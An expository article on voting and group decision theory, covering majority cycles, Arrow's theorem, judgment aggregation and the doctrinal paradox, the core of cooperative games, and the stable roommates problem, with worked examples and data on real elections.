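Suppose five housemates' favorite temperatures are 17, 18, 20, 21 and 23 degrees. 20 degrees beats any lower temperature with the votes of the three whose favorites are 20, 21 and 23, and it beats any higher one with the votes of those whose favorites are 17, 18 and 20. The middle voter's favorite is always a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd. Unlike the housemates who each accepted a range of temperatures, these five may have no temperature they all find comfortable.

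Alice, Bob and Cory's preferences are not single-peaked, whatever order the options are placed in along a line. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last. Since Alice, Bob and Cory each rank a different option last, one of them must rank the middle option last.

In 2011, Ballester and Haeringer proved that a group's preferences are single-peaked on some line exactly when neither of these patterns occurs:

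- Three voters each rank a different one of three options last.
- Two voters rank three options in opposite orders, but both prefer a fourth option to the one in the middle.

Suppose two voters rank four options, one as W, X, Y, Z and the other as W, Z, Y, X. Their last choices, Z and X, have to be at the ends of the line. If the order is X, Y, W, Z, the first voter prefers the options on both sides of Y to Y itself. If the order is X, W, Y, Z, the second voter does. Neither order works for both voters.

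This two-voter pattern is harmless by itself because two voters can't form a majority cycle, and both voters here put W first. Even when three voters all have different last choices, only two of the eight possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. Single-peakedness is therefore stricter than necessary for avoiding cycles. Its advantage is that when it holds, we know the winner is the middle voter's favorite.

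Neither pattern involves more than three voters, so a group of three or more has single-peaked preferences exactly when every three of its members do. The theorem guarantees that one order of the options works for the whole group, even if each triple is checked using a different order.

Cycles become possible again when the options vary along two lines, such as economic and social policy. Elkind and colleagues discuss an extension of single-peakedness in which an option counts as being between two others only if it is between them on every line. If Y is in the middle on one line and X is in the middle on the other, no option is between the others on both, so the definition allows every ranking, including Alice's, Bob's and Cory's. Any rankings of up to four options fit on two lines, and any rankings of up to 16 fit on three.

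### Requiring more than a majority

A group can also avoid cycles by demanding more votes. With m options, no cycle is possible if one option beats another only when more than a fraction

(m − 1)/m

of the voters prefer it. The threshold is two-thirds for three options and three-quarters for four.

The proof counts the voters who oppose each comparison in a cycle. A cycle of m options has m comparisons, and fewer than 1/m of the voters oppose each one. Even if no voter opposes more than one comparison, the opponents make up less than the whole group. At least one voter therefore supports every comparison in the cycle, which is impossible because a ranking can't contain a cycle. The argument also covers shorter cycles, since they have fewer comparisons.

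A lower threshold still allows cycles. Suppose four voters rank four options WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY. Three of the four prefer W to X, three prefer X to Y, three prefer Y to Z, and three prefer Z to W. With 100 voters and 100 options, the same construction produces a cycle in which 99% of voters support each decision.

The **Nakamura number** extends this reasoning to other voting rules. A group of voters is "winning" if its members can make one option beat another by all preferring it. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups with no voter belonging to all of them. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that every possible set of rankings leaves some option unbeaten exactly when there are fewer options than the Nakamura number.

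Among three voters, any two form a winning group under majority rule. Any two of these pairs share a voter, but no voter belongs to all three, so the Nakamura number is 3. Majority rule therefore always leaves at least one option unbeaten when there are two options, but with three, the majority preferences can form a cycle in which every option is beaten.

If an option needs q votes out of n to win, a winning group can leave out at most n − q voters. It therefore takes n/(n − q) winning groups, rounded up, to leave out every voter at least once, and this number of groups is the Nakamura number when q is less than n. With 100 voters and a quota of 67, the Nakamura number is 4, because 100/33 is just above 3, so the rule is safe with three options. Four options require a quota of at least 76.

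If one voter belongs to every winning group, that voter has a veto, and no number of options can produce a cycle.

A high quota leads to deadlock. With a threshold above two-thirds, Alice, Bob and Cory can act only if all three agree, and they don't all agree on how to rank any two options. All three options are unbeaten, so the votes give the group no reason to choose one over another. If X is the current policy, it stays in place even though two of the three would prefer Z. The problem gets worse as options are added. With ten options and 100 voters, the quota must be at least 91, which lets any ten voters block a change.

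### Arrow's theorem

The cycle might seem to be a fault of majority voting that a better way of comparing two options could fix. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, rules this out. It concerns rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking, which may include ties. With at least two voters and at least three options, Arrow proved that no such rule has all of these properties:

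- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks X and Y.
- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

Independence makes a rule a collection of separate pairwise comparisons. Majority voting has all three properties but does not produce a ranking for Alice, Bob and Cory.

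Part of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose a rule for three voters satisfies unanimity and independence, and treats all the voters alike and all the options alike. Every two-to-one split must then have the same kind of result, and there are three possibilities:

- If the larger side wins, Alice, Bob and Cory's rankings produce the original cycle.
- If the smaller side wins, they produce the same cycle in reverse.
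- If the result is a tie, suppose two voters have Alice's ranking and one has Bob's. The group must rank X level with both Y and Z, but everyone prefers Y to Z.

A rule that requires all three votes avoids cycles, but it doesn't produce a ranking if we treat deadlock as a tie.

Arrow's theorem also covers rules that treat voters or options differently. A group could decide between X and Y by majority and between Y and Z by a two-thirds vote, and let Bob choose between X and Z. Some set of voters' rankings would still lead to results that don't form a ranking. The trouble comes from settling each comparison separately, whatever method the group uses.

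Rules that don't satisfy independence can always produce a ranking. The Borda count, for example, gives each option points for its position on each ballot. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of voters rank the options X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. With 100 voters, two points for first place and one for second, Y wins with 140 points to 120 for X and 40 for Z. If Z withdraws, X beats Y by 60 votes to 40, even though no voter has changed their mind about X and Y.

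A rule can base its ranking on pairwise results alone, as long as it combines them. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) adapts PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, to use all the margins of victory at once. But no rule can satisfy every majority in a cycle, because whichever option comes first would lose a two-way vote to one of the others.

### How often majorities cycle

Arrow's theorem shows that some combinations of rankings cause problems, but not how common they are. If each of three voters picks one of the six rankings of three options at random, there are 6³ = 216 equally likely results. A cycle occurs when the voters hold the three rankings from either trio listed earlier, one each. Each trio can be divided among the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 results, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle.

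As the number of voters grows, the chance rises to about 8.8%. If the three majority decisions were independent coin tosses, the chance would be 25%, because two of the eight combinations of results are cycles. But a voter who prefers X to Y has only a one-in-three chance of also preferring Y to Z, which makes it harder for all three decisions to line up. For large groups, the exact value approaches

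1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

Cycles are more likely when there are more options. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, the share of cases without a Condorcet winner rises from about 8% with three options to about 48% with ten.

Real elections have far fewer cycles. Todd and Volić looked for a Condorcet winner in several collections of ranked ballots:

| Votes | Number examined | Number without a Condorcet winner |
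|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian elections | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the three collections, or about 0.8%, had no Condorcet winner, compared with about 26% of the online polls, most of which were small. Ties are more common in small polls, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found cycles in 17% of an earlier set of its polls with at least ten votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100.

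Both US cases were close. In two-way comparisons from a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the narrowest of the three margins was 46 votes.

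Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, converting respondents' ratings of parties or candidates into rankings. They found one cycle that left an election without a Condorcet winner, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and none in parliamentary elections. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they gave more weight to groups that the survey had underrepresented. They also found five cycles among the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates within each election. If voters had ranked the options at random, we would expect about 700.

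In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) gathered 7,582 sets of rankings, mainly from sports, music charts and quality indicators rather than from votes by people. In a Tour de France "election", for instance, each stage counts as one vote, ranking the riders by time. Most of the elections they sampled from this collection had a Condorcet winner.

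### Why cycles are rare

Voters avoid cycles even though their rankings rarely satisfy the conditions that rule cycles out. In *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?*, Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2015) observe that real elections are almost never single-peaked or value-restricted, because there are usually some "mavericks" with unusual rankings. One maverick can be enough to break either condition. Finding the smallest set of voters whose removal restores the condition is NP-hard, much like finding the fewest agents to drop from a group in conflict.

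A majority cycle depends on how many voters have each ranking, so a few mavericks usually make no difference. To see how the numbers matter, notice that a voter who ranks three options X, Y, Z and one who ranks them Z, Y, X cancel each other out in every comparison. We can therefore subtract the number of voters with each ranking from the number with the opposite one:

- a = voters with XYZ minus voters with ZYX
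- b = voters with YZX minus voters with XZY
- c = voters with ZXY minus voters with YXZ

X then beats Y by a + c − b votes, Y beats Z by a + b − c, and Z beats X by b + c − a. All three margins are positive exactly when each of a, b and c is smaller than the sum of the other two. Any two margins add up to twice one of these numbers, so a, b and c must then all be positive. For a cycle in the opposite direction, they must all be negative.

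Suppose Y is the middle option on a left-right scale. If most voters judge options by their distance on that scale, few will rank Y last. Voters who rank the options YZX will then outnumber those who rank them XZY, which makes b positive, and voters who rank them YXZ will outnumber those who rank them ZXY, which makes c negative. No cycle is possible in either direction, even if hundreds of voters rank Y last.

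For example, suppose 1,001 voters have these rankings:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| XYZ | 300 |
| YXZ | 200 |
| YZX | 201 |
| ZYX | 200 |
| XZY | 50 |
| ZXY | 50 |

All six rankings occur, so value restriction fails, but Y still beats X by 601 votes to 400 and Z by 701 to 300. The 100 voters who rank Y last are too few to create a cycle.

The survey data support this explanation. Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties farther from their own position on the left-right scale and were less likely to rank centrist parties last. But the scale doesn't capture everything. Describing the pattern of ratings took three dimensions in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%. Cycles are possible in theory with two or more dimensions, so their rarity depends on how voters are distributed.

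Even close results don't necessarily put a group near a cycle. In the survey of the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks, a green party, by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so it was the Condorcet winner. A cycle that kept D66 ahead of GroenLinks would require reversing both of the other results. The only ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, which puts the centrist party last. Sixteen more respondents with that ranking would have been enough, but only about 5% of the sample had it, and most other additional respondents would either not help or widen at least one of the two margins.

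## Three judges deciding a legal case

Majority decisions can contradict one another on yes-or-no questions as well as on rankings. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable exactly when there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q). Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, take the example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager:

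| | Contract (p) | Broken (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the **doctrinal paradox**, each judge applies the law correctly. But if the court decides each question by majority, it finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but that the defendant is not liable.

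The pairs to compare in this case are pairs of the court's conclusions, not of judges. Nobody expects the judges to agree, and judge 1 disagrees with the other two about liability. Any two of the court's conclusions are consistent, and one of the judges holds both: judge 1 finds a contract and a breach, judge 2 finds a contract but no liability, and judge 3 finds a breach but no liability. The conclusions break the law's rule only when all three are combined.

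### The median property

A **minimal inconsistent** set is a minimal conflict group of propositions that contradict each other only when all of them are taken together. "There was a contract", "the defendant broke it" and "the defendant is not liable" form such a set. "The defendant is liable" and "there was no contract" form a smaller one.

A list of propositions, together with their denials, has the **median property** if none of its minimal inconsistent sets has more than two members. Comparing conclusions two at a time then finds every contradiction, just as comparing ranges two at a time finds every conflict over a price.

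Nehring and Puppe proved in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* that majority voting is guaranteed to give consistent conclusions if and only if the list has this property. The theorem assumes an odd number of judges, at least three, who each answer every question consistently.

One direction holds because any two majorities share at least one judge. Suppose the list has the median property but the court's conclusions are inconsistent. Then two of those conclusions contradict each other. A majority accepted each one, so at least one judge accepted both, which a consistent judge cannot do.

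For the other direction, we can take any two members, A and B, of any minimal inconsistent set with three or more members. Suppose one judge accepts everything in the set except A, another accepts everything except B, and a third accepts only A and B. No judge accepts the whole set, so each can be consistent, but every proposition in it gets at least two votes. If A is the contract and B is the breach, these are judges 3, 2 and 1 from the table. For a larger court, we can add judges of the first two kinds in equal numbers.

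The property's name comes from a geometric version of the theorem. Nehring and Puppe count one view as lying between two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. A median of three views lies between every pair of them. A median of the three judges' views would have to include a contract (shared by judges 1 and 2), a breach (judges 1 and 3) and no liability (judges 2 and 3). The judges have no median because the law rules out that combination. Majority voting is always consistent if every three permissible views have a median.

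For some lists of questions, majority voting cannot produce a contradiction. If the court votes only on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant is liable, the only possible contradiction is liability without a contract, which involves two conclusions. The three judges would then find a contract and no liability. Those findings are consistent, but they imply that the defendant did not break the contract, and two of the judges think the defendant did. Questions about a single amount are safe too. If the judges vote on whether the damage exceeds $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, any contradiction is between two answers, such as "more than $20,000" and "not more than $10,000".

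### Requiring more votes

When a list has larger minimal inconsistent sets, the court can still avoid contradictions by demanding more than a majority. Let k be the size of the largest such set, and suppose the court accepts a proposition when at least m of its n judges do. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, show that the court's conclusions are always consistent exactly when

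m > n − n/k

For the contract case, k = 3. With nine judges, m must be more than 6, so the court needs seven votes. The count of opponents that ruled out majority cycles also works here. If three conclusions get at least seven votes each, they have at most six opponents in total, so at least three judges accept them all. Six votes are not enough, because if three judges vote like each judge in the table, "contract", "broken" and "not liable" get six votes each.

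The required quota rises toward unanimity as liability depends on more findings. If liability depended on eight separate findings, those findings and "not liable" would form a minimal inconsistent set of nine propositions, and a court of nine judges would have to be unanimous. On very small courts, however, a simple majority can be enough. A majority of four judges is three, which exceeds 4 − 4/3, so four judges deciding the contract case by majority can tie but cannot reach inconsistent conclusions.

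A high quota leaves questions undecided. When the nine judges split into three equal camps, a court with a quota of seven decides nothing, because six votes are too few to find a contract and three are too few to deny one. The court can also accept the reasons for a verdict without reaching it. If seven judges find a contract and seven find a breach, as few as five may find both, which is too few to decide liability. Dietrich and List prove that when k is more than 2, among rules that use the same quota for every question, only unanimity ensures that the court accepts whatever follows from its other conclusions.

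Different propositions can have different quotas. To guarantee consistency, the quotas for the members of each minimal inconsistent set must then add up to more than n(k − 1), where k is now the size of that set. If the court must also answer every question, only one rule works in the contract case. All the judges must agree to find a contract, a breach or liability, and a single vote is enough to deny any of them. Dietrich and List reach the same result for a government deciding about weapons and military action, and call the rule "questionable". Under this rule, the court of three judges would find no contract, no breach and no liability, a combination that none of the judges accepts.

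### Testing a list before the vote

A court could avoid the problem by checking in advance that its list of questions has the median property. Endriss and colleagues proved that this test is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Showing that a list fails requires finding a set of propositions that is inconsistent even though every two of them are consistent. Confirming that a set is inconsistent can itself be hard, because it means ruling out every situation in which all its members would be true. Testing for minimal inconsistent sets with more than k members is just as hard for any other fixed k.

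The result describes the worst case, for lists of arbitrarily complicated propositions. We can test the contract list by hand, and the number of judges doesn't affect how much work this takes. For longer lists, Endriss and colleagues suggest using existing software for logical formulas of the form "for every choice of these values, there is a choice of those". After the judges vote, the task is easier because the court only needs to check whether one set of conclusions is consistent.

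### An impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only procedure that fails on the judges' table. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, consider procedures that meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it gives every judge the same weight.
- **Systematicity:** the decision on a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition.

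They proved that no such procedure always gives complete and consistent conclusions when a list contains two propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denials of all three.

The table proves this for three judges. "Contract", "broken" and "not liable" have two votes each, so anonymity and systematicity require the court to accept all of them or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court accepts none, it must accept the opposite of each, since it has to answer every question. It then finds the defendant liable even though it also finds that there was no contract and no breach. For five judges, we can add one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything. This gives each of the three propositions one more vote, so the same argument applies. With an even number of judges, half may find the defendant liable and half not liable, and the procedure would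 have to accept both answers or neither.

A court may be able to avoid this result by relaxing any one of the conditions. It can give up anonymity by letting one judge decide whenever the majorities conflict. It can give up universal domain if its judges are aligned, meaning that they can stand in a line so that, on every question, the judges who say yes are all to one side of those who say no. With an odd number of aligned judges, the majority always agrees with the judge in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three judges in the table cannot line up this way because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

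Porello (2017), in *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics*, replies to results of this kind by requiring the group's conclusions to be consistent only in a weaker logic, while each judge's own views must still satisfy ordinary logic. In linear logic, for example, one kind of "and" joins two statements only if they rest on the same assumptions. If we treat the judges who support a finding as its assumptions, the findings of contract and breach rest on different pairs of judges, so the court cannot combine them into a finding of liability. The majority decisions are then consistent. But the law attaches liability to the two findings regardless of which judges made them, so a plaintiff who won on both would have good reason to object.

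### Voting on the reasons or the verdict

Of the conditions, courts have most reason to drop systematicity, because a verdict is supposed to follow from the findings. In a premise-based vote, the judges vote only on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it, and the court derives the verdict from the results. The three judges answer yes to both questions by two votes to one, so the court finds the defendant liable, although two of the judges think the defendant is not liable.

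This method can even produce a decision that every voter opposes. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three workers accept each condition, so a premise-based vote approves the sacrifice.

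The members also have to agree on which propositions are the premises. Dietrich and List study groups that vote on questions in sequence and let earlier answers settle later ones. If the judges start with the contract and the breach, the defendant is liable. If they start with the contract and liability, they must conclude there was no breach. If they start with the breach and liability, they must conclude there was no contract. These three orders give different results, each matching one judge's view.

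Premise-based voting also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Judge 2 believes that there was a contract but that the defendant did not break it. Judge 2 can get the verdict "not liable" by voting that there was no contract. The court would then find, by two votes to one, that there was no contract, although two of its three judges believe there was one. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, makes this objection to Pettit and List's view that a group which corrects its members' majority views forms attitudes of its own. Moen argues that if members vote strategically, their preferences determine the group's conclusions and there is nothing left for the procedure to correct.

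Alternatively, the judges can vote only on liability. The defendant then wins by two votes to one, and the court avoids contradictory findings because it makes none. The two judges in the majority could not write a joint explanation, since judge 2 thinks there was no breach and judge 3 thinks there was no contract. This is a serious problem for a court, which has to justify its verdict with reasons, as Slavkovik (2016) points out in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*.

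### Choosing the closest consistent view

A third remedy considers all the questions together. For each consistent view, we count the answers on which it differs from each judge's, and choose the view with the lowest total:

| Contract, broken, liable | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
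| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The court has to reverse one of its three majority decisions, and each passed by two votes to one, so three views tie. These views differ on liability, so the court still needs a way to break the tie.

When the majorities differ in size, the method reverses the narrowest one. Suppose four of nine judges vote like judge 1, three like judge 2 and two like judge 3. The majorities are 7 to 2 for a contract, 6 to 3 for a breach and 5 to 4 against liability. The closest consistent view is that there was a contract, the defendant breached it and the defendant is liable. This view differs from the judges' votes in 10 places, compared with 12 for the next closest.

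The verdict now depends on more than the vote on liability. If all five judges who oppose liability had voted like judge 2, that vote would still be 5 to 4 against, but the majority decisions would be consistent. The closest view is always the majority view when the majorities are consistent, so the defendant would win.

Finding the closest view can also take a lot of computation when the list is long. Endriss and colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and probably harder. They suggest that methods for a similar problem, finding the ranking closest to a set of voters' rankings, may make it manageable in practice.

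## Splitting money and choosing roommates

The losing side in court has to accept the verdict, but members of many other groups can leave and make their own arrangements. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cory can have 300 dollars if at least two of them agree on how to divide it. If only two of them were involved, they could settle on any division, because neither could get anything alone.

With all three involved, no division lasts. If each gets 100, Ann and Bob can cut Cory out and take 150 each. Cory can then offer Bob 200 and keep 100, which is better for both of them. Ann, who now has nothing, can offer Cory 150 and keep 150. Each change makes two of the three better off, so the divisions can form a majority cycle.

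To keep each pair from leaving, the shares a, b and c would have to satisfy

a + b ≥ 300, a + c ≥ 300, b + c ≥ 300

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 900, so the shares would have to total at least 450, but the group has only 300.

A **blocking coalition** is a subgroup whose members would all do better by leaving the proposed arrangement and acting together. The **core** is the set of arrangements that no coalition blocks, and for Ann, Bob and Cory it is empty.

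### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Let v(S) be the amount of money that a group S can secure by itself. Here v(S) is 0 for one person and 300 for two or three. A division of the whole group's money is in the core if every group S receives at least v(S) in total. If a group received less, its members could leave and divide v(S) so that each of them got more.

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently found the exact condition for the core to be non-empty. Suppose people can divide their working week among several groups, and a group operates only when all its members take part. Group S operates for a fraction λ(S) of the week and earns that fraction of v(S). The schedule is **balanced** if each person's fractions add up to 1. The **Bondareva–Shapley theorem** states that the core is non-empty exactly when people can't earn more in total under any balanced schedule than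 by all working together for the full week.

Suppose each pair of Ann, Bob and Cory operates for half the week. Everyone belongs to two pairs, so everyone's week is full. The schedule earns

½ × 300 + ½ × 300 + ½ × 300 = 450

This is more than 300, so the core is empty.

*Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (Andreescu and Šunić, 2007) proves one direction of the theorem in a single line. If a division is in the core, the members of each group together receive at least what that group could earn. If we multiply each group's total share by λ(S) and add the results, each person's share is counted exactly once, because that person's fractions add up to 1. The schedule therefore earns no more than the sum of everyone's shares, which is what the whole group earns.

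The other direction uses linear programming, a method for finding the best solution that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. In *Cores of 3-distant convex games*, Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest total payment that keeps every group from leaving. By a standard result called duality, this total equals the most that a balanced schedule can earn. If no balanced schedule earns more than the whole group, the group can afford the payments. Bondareva's proof used duality, while Shapley's used the geometry of convex cones, according to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025).

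The core is non-empty if the three people together can earn at least 450. At exactly 450, the only stable division is 150 each, because anyone who received more would leave the other two with less than 300. At 480, a division is stable if nobody gets more than 180.

The pairs don't have to earn equal amounts. Suppose Ann and Bob can earn 300, Ann and Cory 240, and Bob and Cory 180, and nobody can earn anything alone. Half the sum is 360, so a stable division exists only if the three can earn at least 360 together. At exactly 360, the only stable division gives Ann 180, Bob 120 and Cory 60. Bando and colleagues note that, for any three people, comparing the group's earnings with half the sum of the pairs' earnings is enough to determine whether a stable division exists, provided that separate groups never lose by merging.

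### Stable divisions in larger groups

A stable group can contain an unstable one. Suppose it takes two workers to carry a load, and each load is worth 300. Three workers can carry only one load, so they are in the same position as Ann, Bob and Cory. Four workers can carry two loads and take 150 each, and no subgroup can do better. Adding a fifth worker makes the group unstable again, because five workers can still carry only two loads, worth 600 in total. For the group to be stable, each of the ten pairs would have to receive at least 300. Each worker belongs to four pairs, so the shares would have to total at least 10 × 300 / 4 = 750.

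Every subgroup of a compatible group is also compatible, but no similar rule holds here, because a new worker brings new opportunities as well as a new claim on the money.

A stable division always exists if each person adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Shapley called such situations convex games. To find a stable division, we can line the people up and pay each of them the amount they add to the people ahead of them. If a group S might leave, each of its members is paid at least as much as they would add to just the members of S ahead of them. Those smaller amounts sum to v(S), so the members of S together receive at least v(S).

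Convexity is a stricter condition than a non-empty core requires. If each pair among three people can earn 300 and nobody can earn anything alone, the game is convex only when all three can earn at least 600 together, but the core is non-empty once they can earn 450.

A division in the core can still leave one agent preferring a smaller group. In an example from Andreescu and Šunić, one rule for dividing earnings gives agent 1 about 1.64 in a group of four but 1.71 if agent 4 is absent. Agents 2 and 3 would each fall from 1.64 to 1.14, so they have no reason to exclude agent 4. The Shapley value, which averages the amount each agent adds over all possible orders of joining, avoids such cases in convex games.

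Bando and colleagues study games that may break the convexity condition only when two groups differ by swapping one member for another. This can happen when every group of two or more has to pay a fixed cost to coordinate. They prove that such a game with n agents has a core exactly when

v(N) ≥ [v(N without 1) + … + v(N without n)] / (n − 1)

where N is the whole group. With ten agents, this requires only 11 amounts, one for the whole group and one for each group of nine. So it is the largest subgroups that matter here, not the pairs. But somebody must already know that the game has the required structure, which is a condition on groups of every size.

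Giving one person a veto also makes a stable division possible, though perhaps not an attractive one. If no agreement about the 300 dollars is valid without Ann, the only division in the core gives her all of it. Any division that gives Bob something fails because Ann and Cory can agree to split his share between them, and Ann and Bob can do the same with anything given to Cory.

### Four roommates

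People can also form unstable groups when there is no money to divide. In Gale and Shapley (2013), *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper, four people have to share two double rooms:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob | Cory | Dan |
| Bob | Cory | Ann | Dan |
| Cory | Ann | Bob | Dan |
| Dan | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |

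A pairing is stable if no two people prefer each other to their current roommates. There are only three ways to pair four people, and each has a blocking pair:

| Pairing | Who would leave | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ann with Bob, Cory with Dan | Bob and Cory | Bob prefers Cory to Ann, and Cory prefers Bob to Dan. |
| Ann with Cory, Bob with Dan | Ann and Bob | Ann prefers Bob to Cory, and Bob prefers Ann to Dan. |
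| Ann with Dan, Bob with Cory | Ann and Cory | Cory prefers Ann to Bob, and Ann prefers Cory to Dan. |

Whoever shares with Dan wants to leave, and one of the other two is always willing to take that person in, whatever Dan prefers.

Checking pairs is enough to test any one room assignment, because only two people can share a room. With ten people, that means checking the 40 pairs who don't share a room. But there are 945 ways to divide ten people into pairs, and checking the assignments one at a time soon becomes impractical in larger groups.

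### Irving's algorithm

The computer scientist Donald Knuth conjectured that deciding whether a stable pairing exists is NP-hard. Robert Irving disproved this in 1985 (assuming P ≠ NP) with an algorithm that quickly finds a stable pairing or shows that none exists.

The algorithm begins with each person making an offer to their first choice. Anyone who receives several offers holds the best and rejects the rest, and those who are rejected make an offer to the next person on their list. Each rejection rules out a pair permanently. Suppose Bob rejects Dan while holding an offer from Ann. If Bob and Dan were paired anyway, Bob would leave Dan for Ann, and Ann would agree because everyone she prefers to Bob has already rejected her.

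In Gale and Shapley's example, Ann makes an offer to Bob, Bob to Cory, and Cory to Ann. Each then holds an offer from their second choice and rejects Dan. Dan has nobody left to ask, so no stable pairing exists.

If everyone ends up holding an offer, each person crosses out all the names below the one they hold, and the people crossed out do the same in return. Some choices may still remain. Suppose these are the preferences instead:

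| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob | Dan | Cory |
| Bob | Cory | Ann | Dan |
| Cory | Dan | Bob | Ann |
| Dan | Ann | Cory | Bob |

Everyone's first offer succeeds, and each person has two names left on their list. If Ann shares with Bob, Cory must share with Dan, so either Ann and Cory both get their first choices or neither does. Irving called this an "all-or-nothing cycle". The algorithm crosses out Ann's and Cory's first choices, which leaves Ann with Dan and Bob with Cory.

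Crossing out these names is safe because whenever a stable pairing gives everyone in the cycle their first remaining choice, another stable pairing gives them all their second. The algorithm repeats this step until either every list has one name, which gives a stable pairing, or some list is empty, which means no stable pairing exists.

### Rings with an odd number of people

In 1991, Jimmy Tan identified exactly what prevents a stable pairing. Tan's **stable partition** arranges people in rings, where each person makes an offer to the next and holds an offer from the one before. A ring of two is an ordinary pair, and a ring of one is a person left alone. The partition must meet two conditions:

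- In a ring of three or more, everyone prefers the next person to the one before.
- No two people who aren't neighbors in a ring prefer each other to the people whose offers they hold.

Tan proved that every set of preferences has at least one stable partition. If the partition contains a ring with an even number of people, we can split that ring into pairs in two ways and keep the partition stable. A ring with an odd number of people can't be split into pairs, and the same odd rings appear in every stable partition. A stable pairing of the whole group therefore exists exactly when there are no odd rings.

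In Gale and Shapley's example, Ann, Bob and Cory form a ring of three, and Dan is alone. The four people in the second table form a single ring. It splits into Ann with Bob and Cory with Dan, or into Ann with Dan and Bob with Cory, and both pairings are stable.

Mertens (2005), in *Random Stable Matchings*, explains the obstruction using a ring in which each member ranks the next person first and the previous person second. If the ring has an odd number of members, at least one has no roommate from the ring. That person is the previous member's first choice and would accept, so the two pair up instead. Tan's theorem also covers less obvious cases, in which members of the ring may prefer some outsiders to each other.

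Odd rings can have any length, so checking groups up to a fixed size is not enough. Suppose five people sit in a circle, and each is willing to share only with the person on either side, preferring the one on the right. Somebody must be left without a roommate, and the neighbor on that person's left would rather share with them. If one or more people leave the circle, the others form one or more chains, and each chain has a stable arrangement, which we can find by pairing the last two people, then the two before them, and so on. The same is true of any larger odd number. These circles are minimal conflict groups if "conflict" means having no stable arrangement.

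Such a conflict arises only if everyone prefers the neighbor on the same side, either all left or all right. If each of the five picks a preferred neighbor by coin toss, only two of the 32 possible results leave the group without a stable arrangement.

### How often a stable pairing exists

Suppose everyone ranks all the others at random. Four people have no stable pairing only if three of them form a ring and all three rank the fourth last. There are four choices for the fourth person and two directions for the ring, which gives eight patterns. Each pattern fixes the rankings of the three people in the ring, and each of them has six possible rankings, so the chance of having no stable pairing is 8/6³ = 1/27.

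Mertens (2015), in *Small random instances of the stable roommates problem*, calculated the exact probability of a stable pairing for groups of up to 12 people:

| People | Chance of a stable pairing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 93.3% |
| 8 | 91.0% |
| 10 | 89.1% |
| 12 | 87.6% |

The calculation for 12 people took about two weeks of computer time. For larger groups, Mertens had already run simulations with up to 20,000 people in 2005. They suggested that for a large number of people, n, the probability is close to

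e × √(2/π) × n^(−1/4) ≈ 2.17 × n^(−1/4)

This gives about 18% for 20,000 people. To halve the probability, the group has to become 16 times as large.

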